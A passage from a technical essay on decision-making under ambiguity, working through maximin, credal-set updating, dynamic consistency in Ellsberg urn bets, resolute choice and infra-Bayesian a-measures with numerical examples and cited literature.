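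The equation depends on three assumptions. First, Grünwald and Halpern assume finitely many signals, outcomes and actions. They expect the results to extend to countable sets with bounded losses, though they haven't checked the details, and they foresee difficulties when a signal can take a continuum of values, since each value may then have probability zero. Second, the agent must be able to randomize. Without a coin to toss, the bettor who must bet on black or white from an urn that is between 30 and 70 per cent black can guarantee a winning chance of only 0.3. But whatever the urn contains, one of the two bets wins with probability at least 0.5, so the two sides of the equation differ. Third, each distribution in C must stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts. A predictor in the environment breaks this condition, and then there is no guarantee that the equation holds or that updating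 P* is harmless.

Even where the conditions hold, P* may not single out the plan. If the bettor can toss a coin, the least favourable urn is half black, and a Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between betting on black, betting on white and tossing the coin, although only the coin guarantees 0.5. P* may also not be unique. In the guessing problem, any distribution in C that leaves Y = 1 at least 50 per cent likely after each signal works as well as independence.

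P* also depends on the stakes. If a winning bet on white paid three times as much as one on black, the least favourable urn would be 70 per cent black. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, point out that a Bayesian uses the same prior for every decision, while a least favourable prior is specific to one decision problem. They prove that updating such a prior always supports the planned action, except after observations to which the prior gives probability zero. Their proof also covers minimax regret, because regret measures all policies against the same benchmark. They use the result to test the plan rather than to vindicate it, by asking whether a sensible person who had seen the data would hold the beliefs in the updated prior.

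Sometimes a worst-case reasoner clearly should not keep to the policy it would have chosen before seeing the data. Lim and Park discuss an example from the economist Jörg Stoye, in which 1,000 patients receive an old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 receive a new one and 99 recover. Nearly everyone would now choose the new treatment. The minimax-regret policy for this kind of trial subtracts half the size of each group from its number of recoveries and selects the treatment with the larger result. The result is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one, so the policy selects the old. Every least favourable prior for the problem assigns probability 1 to the two recovery rates differing by about 0.023, in one direction or the other, so no data can change the size of that difference. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019.

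The example is extreme, because the policy assumes that a fair coin assigned each patient to a treatment, and a fair coin would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in simulations with 1,000 patients, Lim and Park find that the policy has a non-negligible probability of rejecting a treatment that passes a conventional significance test, especially when recovery rates are close to 0 or 1. They doubt that anyone would keep to such a policy without an outside commitment. UDT faces a similar complaint over Demski's agent, which keeps paying Omega every week for the same coin toss. However, that agent believed its prior at the start, and a least favourable prior need not be one that anyone ever believed.

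### When conditioning is safe

The reversal can't occur when the credal set C is rectangular, meaning that C contains its own hull. The hull of C is the set of all joint distributions that combine one member's probabilities for the signals with some member's probabilities for the outcomes after each signal. The outcome probabilities can come from a different member for each signal.

The credal set C in the guessing problem is far from rectangular. One member of C makes Y = 1 impossible after X = 0, another makes it impossible after X = 1, and combining the two conditionals gives a distribution in which Y is never 1. The rectangular hull of C contains every joint distribution of X and Y.

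Grünwald and Halpern prove in Theorem 4.4 that if C is rectangular, any policy made up of actions that are maximin after conditioning is also maximin beforehand. To see why, let m(x) be the worst-case loss after signal x of the action that policy π assigns to it. For a rectangular set, and only in general for such a set, the worst-case loss of the whole policy is

max over P of [ Σₓ P(x) · m(x) ]

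since some member of C combines the worst conditionals for all the signals at once. Lowering any m(x) can't raise this maximum. The agent can therefore choose the best action for each signal separately, as it could with a single prior.

The converse also requires every distribution in C to give every signal a positive probability. Otherwise a plan can be optimal under maximin even if it prescribes a suboptimal guess after a signal that never arrives in the worst case. In one of their examples there are three possible answers. After signal 0, all three are equally likely, so any guess loses 2/3. Signal 1 arrives either half the time or never. If it arrives, the best guess loses 1/2 and the second best loses 3/5. Both are below 2/3, so the worst case for a plan with either guess is that signal 1 never arrives. Maximin therefore ranks the two plans equally in advance, although an agent that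 sees signal 1 prefers the best guess.

Rectangularity is sufficient for this kind of consistency but not necessary. Suppose that X is a fair coin unrelated to Y, and that Y is either certainly 0 or certainly 1. This set of beliefs isn't rectangular, yet guessing Y by tossing a separate fair coin is maximin both before and after seeing X. Guessing whatever X shows is equally good beforehand, because X is itself a fair coin, but once X is seen, that guess is certain to be wrong in the worst case.

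Conditioning every distribution amounts to planning with the hull of C instead of C. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, works this out for cases where all the priors agree on the probability of each observation. In his example, a policy tried elsewhere had an effect there of −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect at home may differ from that by up to 1, but the decision maker believes the expected effect at home is 0. These beliefs fit any prior under which, for some t between 1 and 3, the expected effect at home is −t if the effect elsewhere was −2 and t if it was 2.

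Suppose a report on the trial is right 90 per cent of the time. The expected effect at home is −0.8t after a bad report and 0.8t after a good one, so adopting the policy regardless of the report is worth 0 whatever t is. But a decision maker who assumes the worst case after each report takes t = 3 after a bad one, for −2.4, and t = 1 after a good one, for 0.8. The average is −0.8, so rejecting the policy outright looks better than adopting it outright. The combined beliefs therefore imply an expected effect at home of −0.8, although under every prior in the original set it is 0. The average falls further as the report becomes more accurate, reaching −1 when the report is perfect.

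Lim treats the plan made beforehand as the benchmark and accepts conditioning as extra caution only when the updated sets, averaged over the possible observations, reproduce the set the agent started with. In Lim and Park's alternative remedy, the agent chooses in advance a probability for each possible observation and the set of beliefs it will use after it, then ranks policies by the average of the worst cases. This guarantees consistency and makes beliefs rectangular from the outset, but an agent that did the same with the hull in the guessing problem would have to give up its knowledge that Y = 1 has probability 2/3.

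### A game show with a charge for switching

In the guessing problem, the best policy is to ignore the signal. Grünwald and Halpern show that ignoring it is optimal whenever, for each distribution of Y that the agent considers possible, C also contains a joint distribution with that same distribution of Y in which X and Y are independent (Theorem 5.1). The adversary can then make the signal worthless without changing the distribution of Y. A variant of the Monty Hall problem shows that an agent can't always get the best policy by choosing between conditioning on the signal and ignoring it, or even by conditioning on something coarser than the exact signal.

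A car is behind one of three doors, each with probability 1/3, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat, then offers to let you switch to the other closed door. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and you know nothing about how he chooses. You lose 1 if you end up with a goat, and switching adds a small loss, say 0.1.

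A policy of always switching gets a goat only if the car was behind door 1. Switching also adds 0.1 to the loss, so the policy's expected loss is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43, however the host behaves. If you ignore which door he opened, all three doors seem equally good, so you stay to avoid the extra 0.1, and your expected loss is 2/3.

Suppose instead that you condition on his opening door 2. Let r be the probability that he opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1. The car is then behind your door with probability r/(1 + r), which lies between 0 and 1/2. If you switch with probability q, your worst-case loss is the larger of two amounts:

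- 1 − q + 0.1q, if the car is certainly behind door 3
- 1/2 + 0.1q, if it is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3

The larger amount is lowest at q = 1/2, where both amounts equal 0.55, so you toss a coin to decide whether to switch. The same holds if he opens door 3. Grünwald and Halpern give a switching probability of 1/(2 + ε) for a charge of ε, which is slightly below one half because their formula applies the charge only when the switch loses. This difference doesn't affect their conclusion. With only two possible signals, there is no option between conditioning on the exact signal and ignoring it, and neither leads to the best policy.

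The mistake in conditioning is the same as before. When the host opens door 2, you fear that he opens door 2 whenever he can, and when he opens door 3, you fear that he prefers door 3, but he can't have both habits. A least favourable prior commits you to one view of him, for instance that he chooses evenly. When you update that prior, the probability that the car is behind your door is 1/3 whichever door he opens, so you switch and pay the charge. Maximin therefore gives the textbook answer to the original puzzle without assuming anything about the host.

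### Being best under some distribution

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast maximin with two more permissive rules for choosing with a credal set. Under E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Under maximality, an option is acceptable unless some single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution. All three rules reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has one member.

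Maximin, E-admissibility and maximality give different answers for the urn that is between 30 and 70 per cent black. Suppose the bettor may bet on black, bet on white, or take a sure 0.45, and can't toss a coin to choose between the bets. Maximin recommends the sure 0.45, because each bet might be worth only 0.3. E-admissibility forbids it, because whatever the urn contains, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5. Maximality allows it, because neither bet is better under every distribution. If the bettor can toss a coin, tossing is worth 0.5 under every distribution, so all three rules reject the 0.45. Schervish and colleagues show that maximality, which compares options in pairs, and E-admissibility can still disagree when mixtures are available, if the set of distributions isn't closed.

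If the set of distributions is closed and convex and the agent can choose lotteries over policies, the maximin policy is always E-admissible, because it is best under the least favourable prior. The planned action also remains E-admissible after any observation to which that prior gives positive probability. In the guessing problem, an agent that follows E-admissibility may therefore keep guessing 1 after either signal instead of tossing a coin. A rule that ranks two options only when one is at least as good as the other under every distribution behaves similarly. Always guessing 1 ranks above tossing a coin before the signal, but the two become incomparable after it. Grünwald and Halpern report Walley's result that conditioning every distribution is the right way to update under an ordering of this kind.

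The rules also differ over whether to look at X when looking is free. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes the value of information under a given decision rule from its range of values across the individual distributions in the set. For any one distribution in the guessing problem, the signal is worth between 0, if X and Y are independent, and 1/3, if X reveals Y. Its value is never negative, because an agent can ignore it. But a maximin agent that knows it will condition on the signal and toss a coin expects a loss of 1/2 if it looks and 1/3 if it doesn't, so it would accept an added loss of up to 1/6 to avoid seeing the signal. A maximin agent that keeps to its policy has no reason to do so, since the signal won't change what it does.

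An agent that follows E-admissibility has no reason to pay either, so long as it expects to judge its later guess by the same distribution it uses now. Under each distribution in C, looking and then guessing well is at least as good as not looking, and better than paying to avoid looking. But E-admissibility doesn't require the agent to keep using the same distribution. Guessing 0 is best under some distributions in C after X = 0, and under different ones after X = 1. If the agent uses a distribution that favors guessing 0 in each case, it will always guess 0 and be wrong two times in three, even though E-admissibility would have ruled out that policy before the signal.

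## A bet on an urn with partial information: keeping to a worst-case plan

In the guessing problem, the plan was to ignore the signal, and a Bayesian with a suitable prior would have kept to it too. A worst-case plan is harder to defend when it was best only because of a prize that the agent can no longer win. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, build such a case from another of Ellsberg's urns. This one holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red and wins 1 if the bet is right.

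The game has two versions, which differ only when the ball is yellow. In one version the agent then gets nothing, and in the other it gets 1 without having to bet. We call this payment of 1 the yellow prize.

Hanany and Klibanoff's agent has a credal set C in which black, red and yellow have probabilities 1/3, a and 2/3 − a, with a anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12. This means the agent believes the urn holds between 30 and 50 red balls. The table gives the lowest expected payoff of each bet over this set.

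| | No yellow prize | Yellow prize |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report: plan to bet on black | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Before the report: plan to bet on red | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow": bet on black | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| After "not yellow": bet on red | 3/7 | 3/7 |

Without the yellow prize, the agent plans to bet on black, because it knows how many black balls there are. With the yellow prize, a bet on red wins on exactly 80 balls, the red and yellow ones, while a bet on black wins on the black and yellow ones, and there might be only 70 of those. So the agent plans to bet on red. People typically make the same choices. No single probability distribution fits both, because the first requires black to be more likely than red and the second requires the opposite.

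When the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, it conditions every distribution in C. The probability of black becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + a), which ranges from 4/9 to 4/7, so the probability of red ranges from 3/7 to 5/9. Black has the slightly better worst case. The yellow prize doesn't affect this calculation, so the agent bets on black in both versions and abandons its plan to bet on red. This is again dynamic inconsistency in Grünwald and Halpern's sense, because with the yellow prize, betting on black is worse beforehand even though it is better after "not yellow" and equally good after "yellow".

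Before the report, the agent won if the ball was red or yellow. The yellow prize protected it if the urn held fewer red balls than it hoped, because the urn then held correspondingly more yellow ones. After the report, the agent can win only on red, and it knows little about how many red balls the urn holds.

If the agent can toss a coin to choose its bet, it abandons its plan in both versions of the bet. After it learns "not yellow", tossing the coin guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2, while betting on black guarantees only 4/9. But before the agent learns this, the plan to toss the coin has a worst-case expected payoff of 7/24 without the yellow prize and 5/8 with it, which is lower than that of the best plan in each version.

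Maximum likelihood updating also makes the agent break a plan, but a different one. Under this rule, an agent keeps only the distributions that gave the highest probability to what it has observed. Here it would keep only the distribution with 50 red balls, put the probability of red at 5/9, and bet on red in both versions, breaking its plan to bet on black. If the agent considers only black and red after the report, it must break one of its plans, because it faces the same choice in both versions but planned to choose differently in each.

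### Foreseeing the reversal

An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind can lose money for certain. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) give an example in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, which I apply here to Hanany and Klibanoff's credal set. The yellow prize is on offer, and the agent can bet on black immediately or pay 0.05 to hear the report before choosing a colour. Betting on black now is worth 7/12, or about 0.58, while waiting and then betting on red seems to be worth 2/3 − 0.05, or about 0.62, so the agent pays and waits. If it hears "not yellow", it bets on black after all. Whatever the colour of the ball, it ends up 0.05 poorer than if it had bet on black at the start.

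A sophisticated agent avoids this loss. It predicts what it will later prefer, treats that as fixed, and chooses the best plan it will actually carry out. The term comes from work on inconsistent planning that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s, and Siniscalchi has developed the approach for ambiguity-averse agents. In the example, the agent knows it would bet on black after the report, so it bets on black immediately and saves the fee.

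But this agent will also give up some of its payoff to avoid hearing the report. If the report is coming, the agent expects to bet on black, for a worst case of 7/12. If it could bet on red before hearing the report, its worst case would be 2/3. The difference, 1/12, is the most it would give up to avoid the report. The maximin guesser would likewise give something up to avoid seeing its signal. When the agent can't avoid the report, it bets on black with or without the yellow prize, so it no longer shows the pattern that Ellsberg described.

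Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this agent to a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes. The smoker's urge is physical and he can't reason it away, so it makes sense to plan around it. A credal set, by contrast, is the agent's own model of what it doesn't know. If the model leads the agent to pay to stay ignorant, the agent can change the model. This seems right, but the agent might change either its initial beliefs or only how it uses them after a report.

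### Beliefs that fit the report

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, restrict the initial beliefs. They fix in advance what the agent will learn and when, and assume that the agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage. They then add dynamic consistency and prove that preferences meet all these requirements only if the credal set is rectangular and the agent conditions every distribution in it.

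Epstein and Schneider regard the rectangular hull of a credal set as exactly the enlargement an agent needs if it is to reason backward from its last choice. For the urn, the hull combines any probability of yellow from 1/4 to 5/12 with any probability of black given "not yellow" from 4/9 to 4/7. The worst cases before the report become:

| | No yellow prize | Yellow prize |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to bet on black | 7/12 × 4/9 = 7/27 | 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/9 = 7/12 |
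| Plan to bet on red | 7/12 × 3/7 = 1/4 | 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/7 = 4/7 |

Black is now better in both versions, so the agent never abandons its plan. But the Ellsberg pattern has disappeared, and accommodating that pattern was a main reason for using sets of distributions. The agent must also consider urns that it knows are impossible. The worst case for red with the yellow prize is an urn with 30 yellow balls, about 51 black and about 39 red, although the agent knows that exactly 40 are black.

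The beliefs an agent needs also depend on which report it will receive. If the report were about whether the ball is black, the original set C would already be rectangular, since every distribution in it gives black the same probability. The agent could then keep both C and the Ellsberg pattern without conflict. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't apply only to reports that suit it, since that a ball isn't yellow is an ordinary thing to learn.

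Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but argue that a theory without it can't predict behaviour until someone adds an account of how the agent's earlier and later selves resolve their disagreements. That is a good reason for an economist modelling investors over many periods to assume rectangular beliefs, but a much weaker reason for someone who has counted the black balls to treat their number as uncertain.

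### Beliefs that depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff leave C alone and change which of its distributions the agent conditions. They require that if the agent has planned a bet, this bet must still be among the best available after the report. They compare it only with options that pay the same on yellow, since the agent can no longer change what would have happened there. An agent can satisfy this requirement in three steps:

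1. Find the distributions in C under which the planned bet is the best choice, or ties for best, after the report.
2. Condition at least one of them.
3. If desired, add the conditioned versions of other distributions in C that rate the planned bet at least as highly as that one does, keeping the resulting set convex.

Without the yellow prize, the plan is to bet on black, so the agent needs a distribution under which black is at least as likely as red. In the largest set of distributions it can use, the probability of black given "not yellow" is between 1/2 and 4/7. With the yellow prize, the plan is to bet on red, and in the largest set that probability is between 4/9 and 1/2. When C is rectangular for the report, the largest permitted set is the one obtained by conditioning every distribution in C on that report.

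In this example, the agent retains exactly its least favourable priors. Without the yellow prize, an agent that knew the urn's composition could win with probability 1/3 or a, whichever is larger, and that probability is lowest when there are at most 40 red balls. With the yellow prize, the probability is lowest when there are at least 40. So Hanany and Klibanoff's agent ends up with the beliefs that Grünwald and Halpern's equilibrium would suggest, although it reaches them by asking which beliefs would justify its plan.

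The two updated sets share one member, which makes black and red equally likely. An agent with only this belief would be indifferent between the colours and could follow either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show that one set of beliefs still cannot serve for both versions. They add a third option, the hedge, which pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. Before the agent learns anything about the ball, the hedge has a worst-case value of about 0.31 without the yellow prize and 0.65 with it, so the best plans stay the same. After "not yellow", however, the hedge pays 19/36 for certain, and an agent that thought black and red equally likely would take it instead of following the best plan.

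The agent must now put the probability of black between 19/36 and 4/7 to keep to black, and between 4/9 and 17/36 to keep to red. These ranges don't overlap, so the agent has to hold different beliefs about the same ball after the same report, depending on whether a yellow ball would have paid.

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that the beliefs must depend not only on the plan but also on the menu, meaning the options from which the agent chose the plan. Suppose there is no yellow prize and the agent has planned to bet on black. If the only alternative was the hedge, the agent must put the lowest probability of black at 19/36 or more, as before. Now suppose the only alternative was a bolder bet, which pays 2.2 on black and loses 1 on red. Its worst-case expected payoff beforehand is about 0.317, so the ordinary bet on black is still the better plan. But to keep to that plan after "not yellow",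 the agent must put the lowest probability of black at 5/11 or less. No single set of beliefs can meet both conditions, even though the plan and the report are the same in both cases.

Sometimes no updated beliefs make the agent strictly prefer its original plan, and at most they make it indifferent. Suppose that yellow pays 1 and the agent can divide its stake between two bets. One pays 1 on black and 2 on red, and the other pays 3 on black and nothing on red. Beforehand, the best plan is an even split, which pays 2 on black and 1 on red, and any other division is strictly worse. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, let β be the lowest probability of black in its updated set. If β is below 1/2, the agent prefers a division that pays 1.5 on either colour. If β is above 1/2, it prefers to put everything on the bet that pays 3 on black. If β is exactly 1/2, it is indifferent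 between these two options and the even split. Hanany and Klibanoff use this example to prove that maximin agents can't meet the stronger requirement that a strictly best plan must remain strictly best after updating.

Other decision rules besides maximin also depend on plans. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) extend their approach to many of them, including minimax regret. One example uses a smaller urn in which two thirds of the balls are red or yellow, and either a third or two thirds of those are red. The agent thinks both compositions equally likely but dislikes bets whose chances of winning depend on the composition. After learning that the drawn ball isn't yellow, an ordinary Bayesian gives a probability of about 0.42 to the composition with fewer red balls. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the agent gives it about 0.46 if yellow would have paid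 nothing and about 0.38 if yellow would have paid.

### Resolute choice

An agent can keep to a plan more directly by continuing to evaluate it as a whole. The economist Mark Machina, in 1989, and the philosopher Edward McClennen, in a 1990 book, both argued that an agent's later choices may properly depend on its earlier ones. McClennen called an agent resolute if it follows its plan for this reason. Machina criticized ignoring the part of a decision tree that an agent has already passed and treating the rest as a new problem. This is harmless if the agent's preferences are separable, meaning that what it wants in one event doesn't depend on what it would have received in another. The preferences of the agent with the urn aren't separable, because it values a bet on red more when yellow also pays. If it ignores the yellow branch, it loses its reason for the plan.

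Machina's later work with Schmeidler gives this idea a simple form. To compare two options after a report, the agent fills in what its plan would have paid in the events that the report has excluded, then applies its original preferences. With the yellow prize, it still compares "1 on black or yellow" with "1 on red or yellow" after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. The worst case is still 7/12 for the first and 2/3 for the second, so it bets on red. It doesn't need a special set of updated beliefs or have to discard any distribution.

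Hanany and Klibanoff reject this rule because the preferences it produces after the report may no longer be of the kind the agent started with. The urn shows how this can happen. Suppose that an option pays b on black and r on red, and that yellow would have paid 1. A resolute maximin agent ranks such options after the report by

b/3 + min { a(r − 1) : 1/4 ≤ a ≤ 5/12 }

It gives payoffs on red a weight of 5/12 up to 1, the size of the yellow prize, and a weight of 1/4 beyond that. A maximin agent with a set of beliefs about only black and red changes its weights only where the two colours pay the same, so no such set can reproduce this change. Hanany and Klibanoff think it odd for someone to find the maximin axioms compelling before a report and give them up afterwards. A resolute agent might answer that it still applies maximin, but to whole plans. An agent can also keep a separate record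 of what the excluded events would have paid, as in infra-Bayesian theory.

Resolute choice is the closest idea to UDT in this literature, since a resolute agent also keeps to the plan that was best by its initial beliefs. Hanany and Klibanoff justify their update rule similarly, saying that someone who had to adopt a rule in advance would choose a dynamically consistent one. UDT seems to go further, because a UDT agent follows the plan it would have made even if it never had the chance to make one. This difference doesn't matter for the urn, because the agent knows the whole game from the start.

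As in the guessing problem, keeping the plan is easier to justify than paying Omega, because the planned bet might still be the right one. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, red is the better bet under every distribution in C with more than 40 red balls. An agent could therefore keep to the plan for the urn and still refuse to pay Omega.

### The charge of irrationality

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), a revised version of their critique, that the Ellsberg choices should not count as rational responses to ambiguity. Following Gilboa and Schmeidler, they judge whether choices are rational by whether people would regret them after someone had explained them. They think people who found the Ellsberg choices reasonable would be embarrassed to learn what these choices lead to once information arrives.

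One of their examples is meant to show a fault in agents that keep their plans. A correct bet now pays $10. Before the draw, the agent may spend $3 so that a yellow ball will also pay $10. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's credal set, spending the $3 and planning to bet on red is worth 20/3 − 3, or about $3.67. The best plan without spending it is to bet on black, which is worth about $3.33. So the agent spends the $3. If the ball isn't yellow, it bets on red, although it would have bet on black if it hadn't spent the money. The $3 is gone whichever colour it now picks, so the agent seems to be letting a sunk cost determine its choice, which economics students are taught not to do.

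The agent's bet changes because of the payment it would have received for a yellow ball, not because of the cost. It would also have bet on red if someone had given it the yellow prize for free. The example is therefore another version of the objection that a rational agent shouldn't care about events it knows didn't happen, and an agent that endorses its plan has already rejected that principle.

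Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection to plan-dependent beliefs is harder to answer. On learning that a ball isn't yellow, Hanany and Klibanoff's agent discards different distributions in the two versions of the game, although it has learned the same fact. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, but these also depend on the agent's plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that such updating gives the agent no guidance beyond telling it to form the best plan and stick to it. A Bayesian can wait to see what happens and work out only the choice it faces, which in a large decision tree may take exponentially less effort than finding the best plan in advance. The objection about effort also applies to UDT, but the one about beliefs doesn't, because neither a UDT agent nor a resolute one needs to treat its plan as evidence about the urn.

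One explanation of the Ellsberg choices is that people apply a sensible habit in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to be wary of unknown probabilities. Nobody manipulates the draw in an urn experiment, but on this view people still behave as if they faced Grünwald and Halpern's bookie.

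Nehring (2009) replied in the same journal with *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. He agrees that existing theories of ambiguity aversion fail to show that the Ellsberg choices are rational, but he thinks an agent facing ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake. He argues that robust choices depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. If so, the menu dependence that Hanany and Klibanoff found might not be a defect.

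Brian Hill, who had defended maximin against the charge of excessive pessimism, gives a different answer in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (2020). He argues that the usual definition of dynamic consistency is wrong because it uses a decision tree drawn by the theorist. In his view, consistency concerns an agent's plans, and an agent plans only for situations it thinks might arise. His example is an investor in a drug company that is running a trial. She doesn't know whether the company will publish the full results, reveal only that they weren't bad, or say nothing.

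Suppose the agent thinks it may hear whether the ball is yellow or may hear nothing. With the yellow prize, it expects to prefer black if it hears "not yellow" and red if it hears nothing. Its initial preference for red agrees with its preference in one of the situations it has considered, so Hill sees no inconsistency. He also shows that if the agent's own tree is the theorist's tree, his corrected form of dynamic consistency requires the agent to have rectangular beliefs. Such an agent doesn't make the Ellsberg choices, so an agent that makes them must have a different tree in mind. He extends the argument to claim that an agent will turn down information only if accepting it would interfere with other information it expected to get.

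Hill's account suits the investor, who has to guess what the company will disclose. It is less convincing for Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, because the agent there knows what the report will be about. An agent that accepts Hill's conclusion must hold rectangular beliefs, which again means doubting that 40 of the balls are black. Learning the topic of a future announcement doesn't seem to be a reason to doubt that.

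### A laboratory test

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, tested how people bet on such an urn before and after a report. They ran the experiment in a Mannheim laboratory in December 2008 with 90 participants, nearly all students. The urn was a bucket of table tennis balls, a third in one colour and the rest split in an unknown proportion between two others. In each version of the game, participants chose between the two bets, first with no information about the drawn ball and then assuming that a particular one of the two uncertain colours had been ruled out. Each correct bet paid €4.

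Participants also rated how strongly they preferred each choice, from 0 to 5. Dominiak and colleagues excluded six people who gave at least one rating of 0, since an indifferent person can change colours without being inconsistent. Of the remaining 84 people, 46 made the Ellsberg choices before the report, 32 chose as if they had a single distribution in mind, and six preferred the unknown odds.

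Of the 46 participants who made the Ellsberg choices, only six kept both after the report. Another 35 bet on the same colour in both versions, reversing one choice, and the other five reversed both. Of the 35, 29 bet on the colour whose number they knew, as maximin predicts for an agent that conditions every distribution, and the other six chose as maximum likelihood updating predicts. Across all 84 participants, 32.1 per cent were dynamically consistent, while 77.4 per cent ignored what the excluded colour would have paid when making their later choices.

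Random choices would also have favoured ignoring the excluded colour, since half of all possible answers do so and only a quarter are dynamically consistent, meaning that they stick to the original choices. But among the 52 people who weren't neutral towards ambiguity, 79 per cent ignored the excluded colour and only 12 per cent were dynamically consistent, significantly fewer than chance would produce.

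The experiment is a weaker test of resolute choice than these figures suggest. Participants marked all their bets on one sheet, and someone drew a separate ball for each question. Participants never made a plan for a particular draw and then chose whether to follow it, so even someone who would follow such a plan could have treated each question as a new bet.

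## The same urn with an update that counts the other outcomes

Hanany and Klibanoff's agent keeps to its plan for the urn by discarding distributions that count against the plan. It could instead keep every distribution and record with each one what the excluded outcomes would have been worth. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, began building a theory around such records in 2020. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, a mathematics wiki, describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) for settings where the true distribution may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed. For instance, "Every second digit is 0" stands for the set of all distributions under which that is true, and the agent assumes the worst about the other digits.

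Kosoy and Appel wanted agents with such hypotheses to learn from observations and still be dynamically consistent. They found no good way to do this with sets of probability distributions alone, so they attached two numbers to each distribution.

### A weight and a constant

The basic object is an a-measure, short for "affine measure". Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, define it for a small program they built as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over everything that might happen, λ is a weight and b is a constant, and neither number is negative. If f gives the utility of each outcome, the a-measure values f at

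λ · E_μ[f] + b

where E_μ[f] is the expected value of f under μ. An infradistribution H is a set of a-measures, and it values f at the lowest figure that any member gives:

E_H(f) = min { λ · E_μ[f] + b : (λμ, b) ∈ H }

A credal set is the special case in which every member has a weight of 1 and a constant of 0. Like a credal set, an infradistribution is closed and convex. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the set must give a sure 0 the value 0 and a sure 1 the value 1. Kosoy and Appel add some technical conditions. Under one of them, two sets count as the same infradistribution if they give every f the same value, so members that never give the lowest value make no difference.

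Suppose the agent observes an event L. Write L(s) = 1 for outcomes s inside the event and 0 for outcomes outside it, and let g be the utility the agent would have received outside it. The raw update changes each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → ( λμ · L, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · g] )

The first part keeps the probabilities that μ gave to outcomes inside L, without scaling them to sum to one. A distribution that gave the event a probability of 0.5 therefore keeps fifty times as much weight as one that gave it 0.01, whereas conditioning would give both the same weight. The second part adds to the constant whatever the agent expected to receive outside L.

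### The urn after "not yellow"

In the urn example, each of the agent's distributions gives black probability 1/3, red probability a and yellow probability 2/3 − a, where a is between 1/4 and 5/12. Suppose yellow would have paid 1, and the agent learns that the ball is not yellow.

1. Each distribution starts with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0.
2. Keeping only the part inside "not yellow" leaves 1/3 on black and a on red.
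3. The constant becomes (2/3 − a) × 1, the expected payment for yellow.
4. A bet on black scores 1/3 + (2/3 − a) = 1 − a, which is lowest at a = 5/12, where it is 7/12.
5. A bet on red scores a + (2/3 − a) = 2/3, whatever a is.

If yellow would have paid nothing, the constant stays at 0. Black then scores 1/3, and red scores a, which is 1/4 at its lowest. In both versions, the bets had these same values before the report.

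The raw scores don't yet meet the condition that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. With the yellow prize, even a bet that loses on both remaining colours scores 2/3 − a, or 1/4 at worst. The agent corrects this by subtracting the score of a certain loss, then dividing by the difference between the scores of a certain win and a certain loss.

| | Yellow pays 1 | Yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
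| Certain loss, raw score | 1/4 | 0 |
| Certain win, raw score | 1 | 7/12 |
| Gap | 3/4 | 7/12 |
| Black, rescaled | (7/12 − 1/4) ÷ 3/4 = 4/9 | 1/3 ÷ 7/12 = 4/7 |
| Red, rescaled | (2/3 − 1/4) ÷ 3/4 = 5/9 | 1/4 ÷ 7/12 = 3/7 |

The agent bets on red with the yellow prize and on black without it, as it planned. Rescaling can't change the ranking of the bets, because it subtracts the same number from each score and divides by the same positive number.

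The gap measures how much is still at stake, and it plays the role of the probability of the observation. In the urn, when yellow pays 1, the gap is 3/4, the highest probability of "not yellow" in the credal set. When yellow pays nothing, it is 7/12, the lowest. An agent with a prior over several infradistributions updates each one and then reweights them by their gaps, much as a Bayesian reweights hypotheses by the probability of the evidence under each. A hypothesis under which nothing the agent does matters has a gap of zero and drops out. If it is the only hypothesis, the update fails, just as conditioning fails on an event of probability zero.

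With a single distribution, this procedure gives Bayes' rule. If the agent knows that the urn holds 40 red balls, a is 1/3. With the yellow prize, both bets have a raw score of 2/3, a certain loss scores 1/3 and the gap is 2/3, so each bet is worth 1/2. That is the conditional probability of each colour, and it would be the same if yellow paid nothing. Under a single distribution, the yellow prize adds the same constant to every bet's score, and the subtraction removes it. When there are several distributions, each has its own constant, so the prize can change which distribution is the worst case for a given bet.

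### Rules that look only at the report

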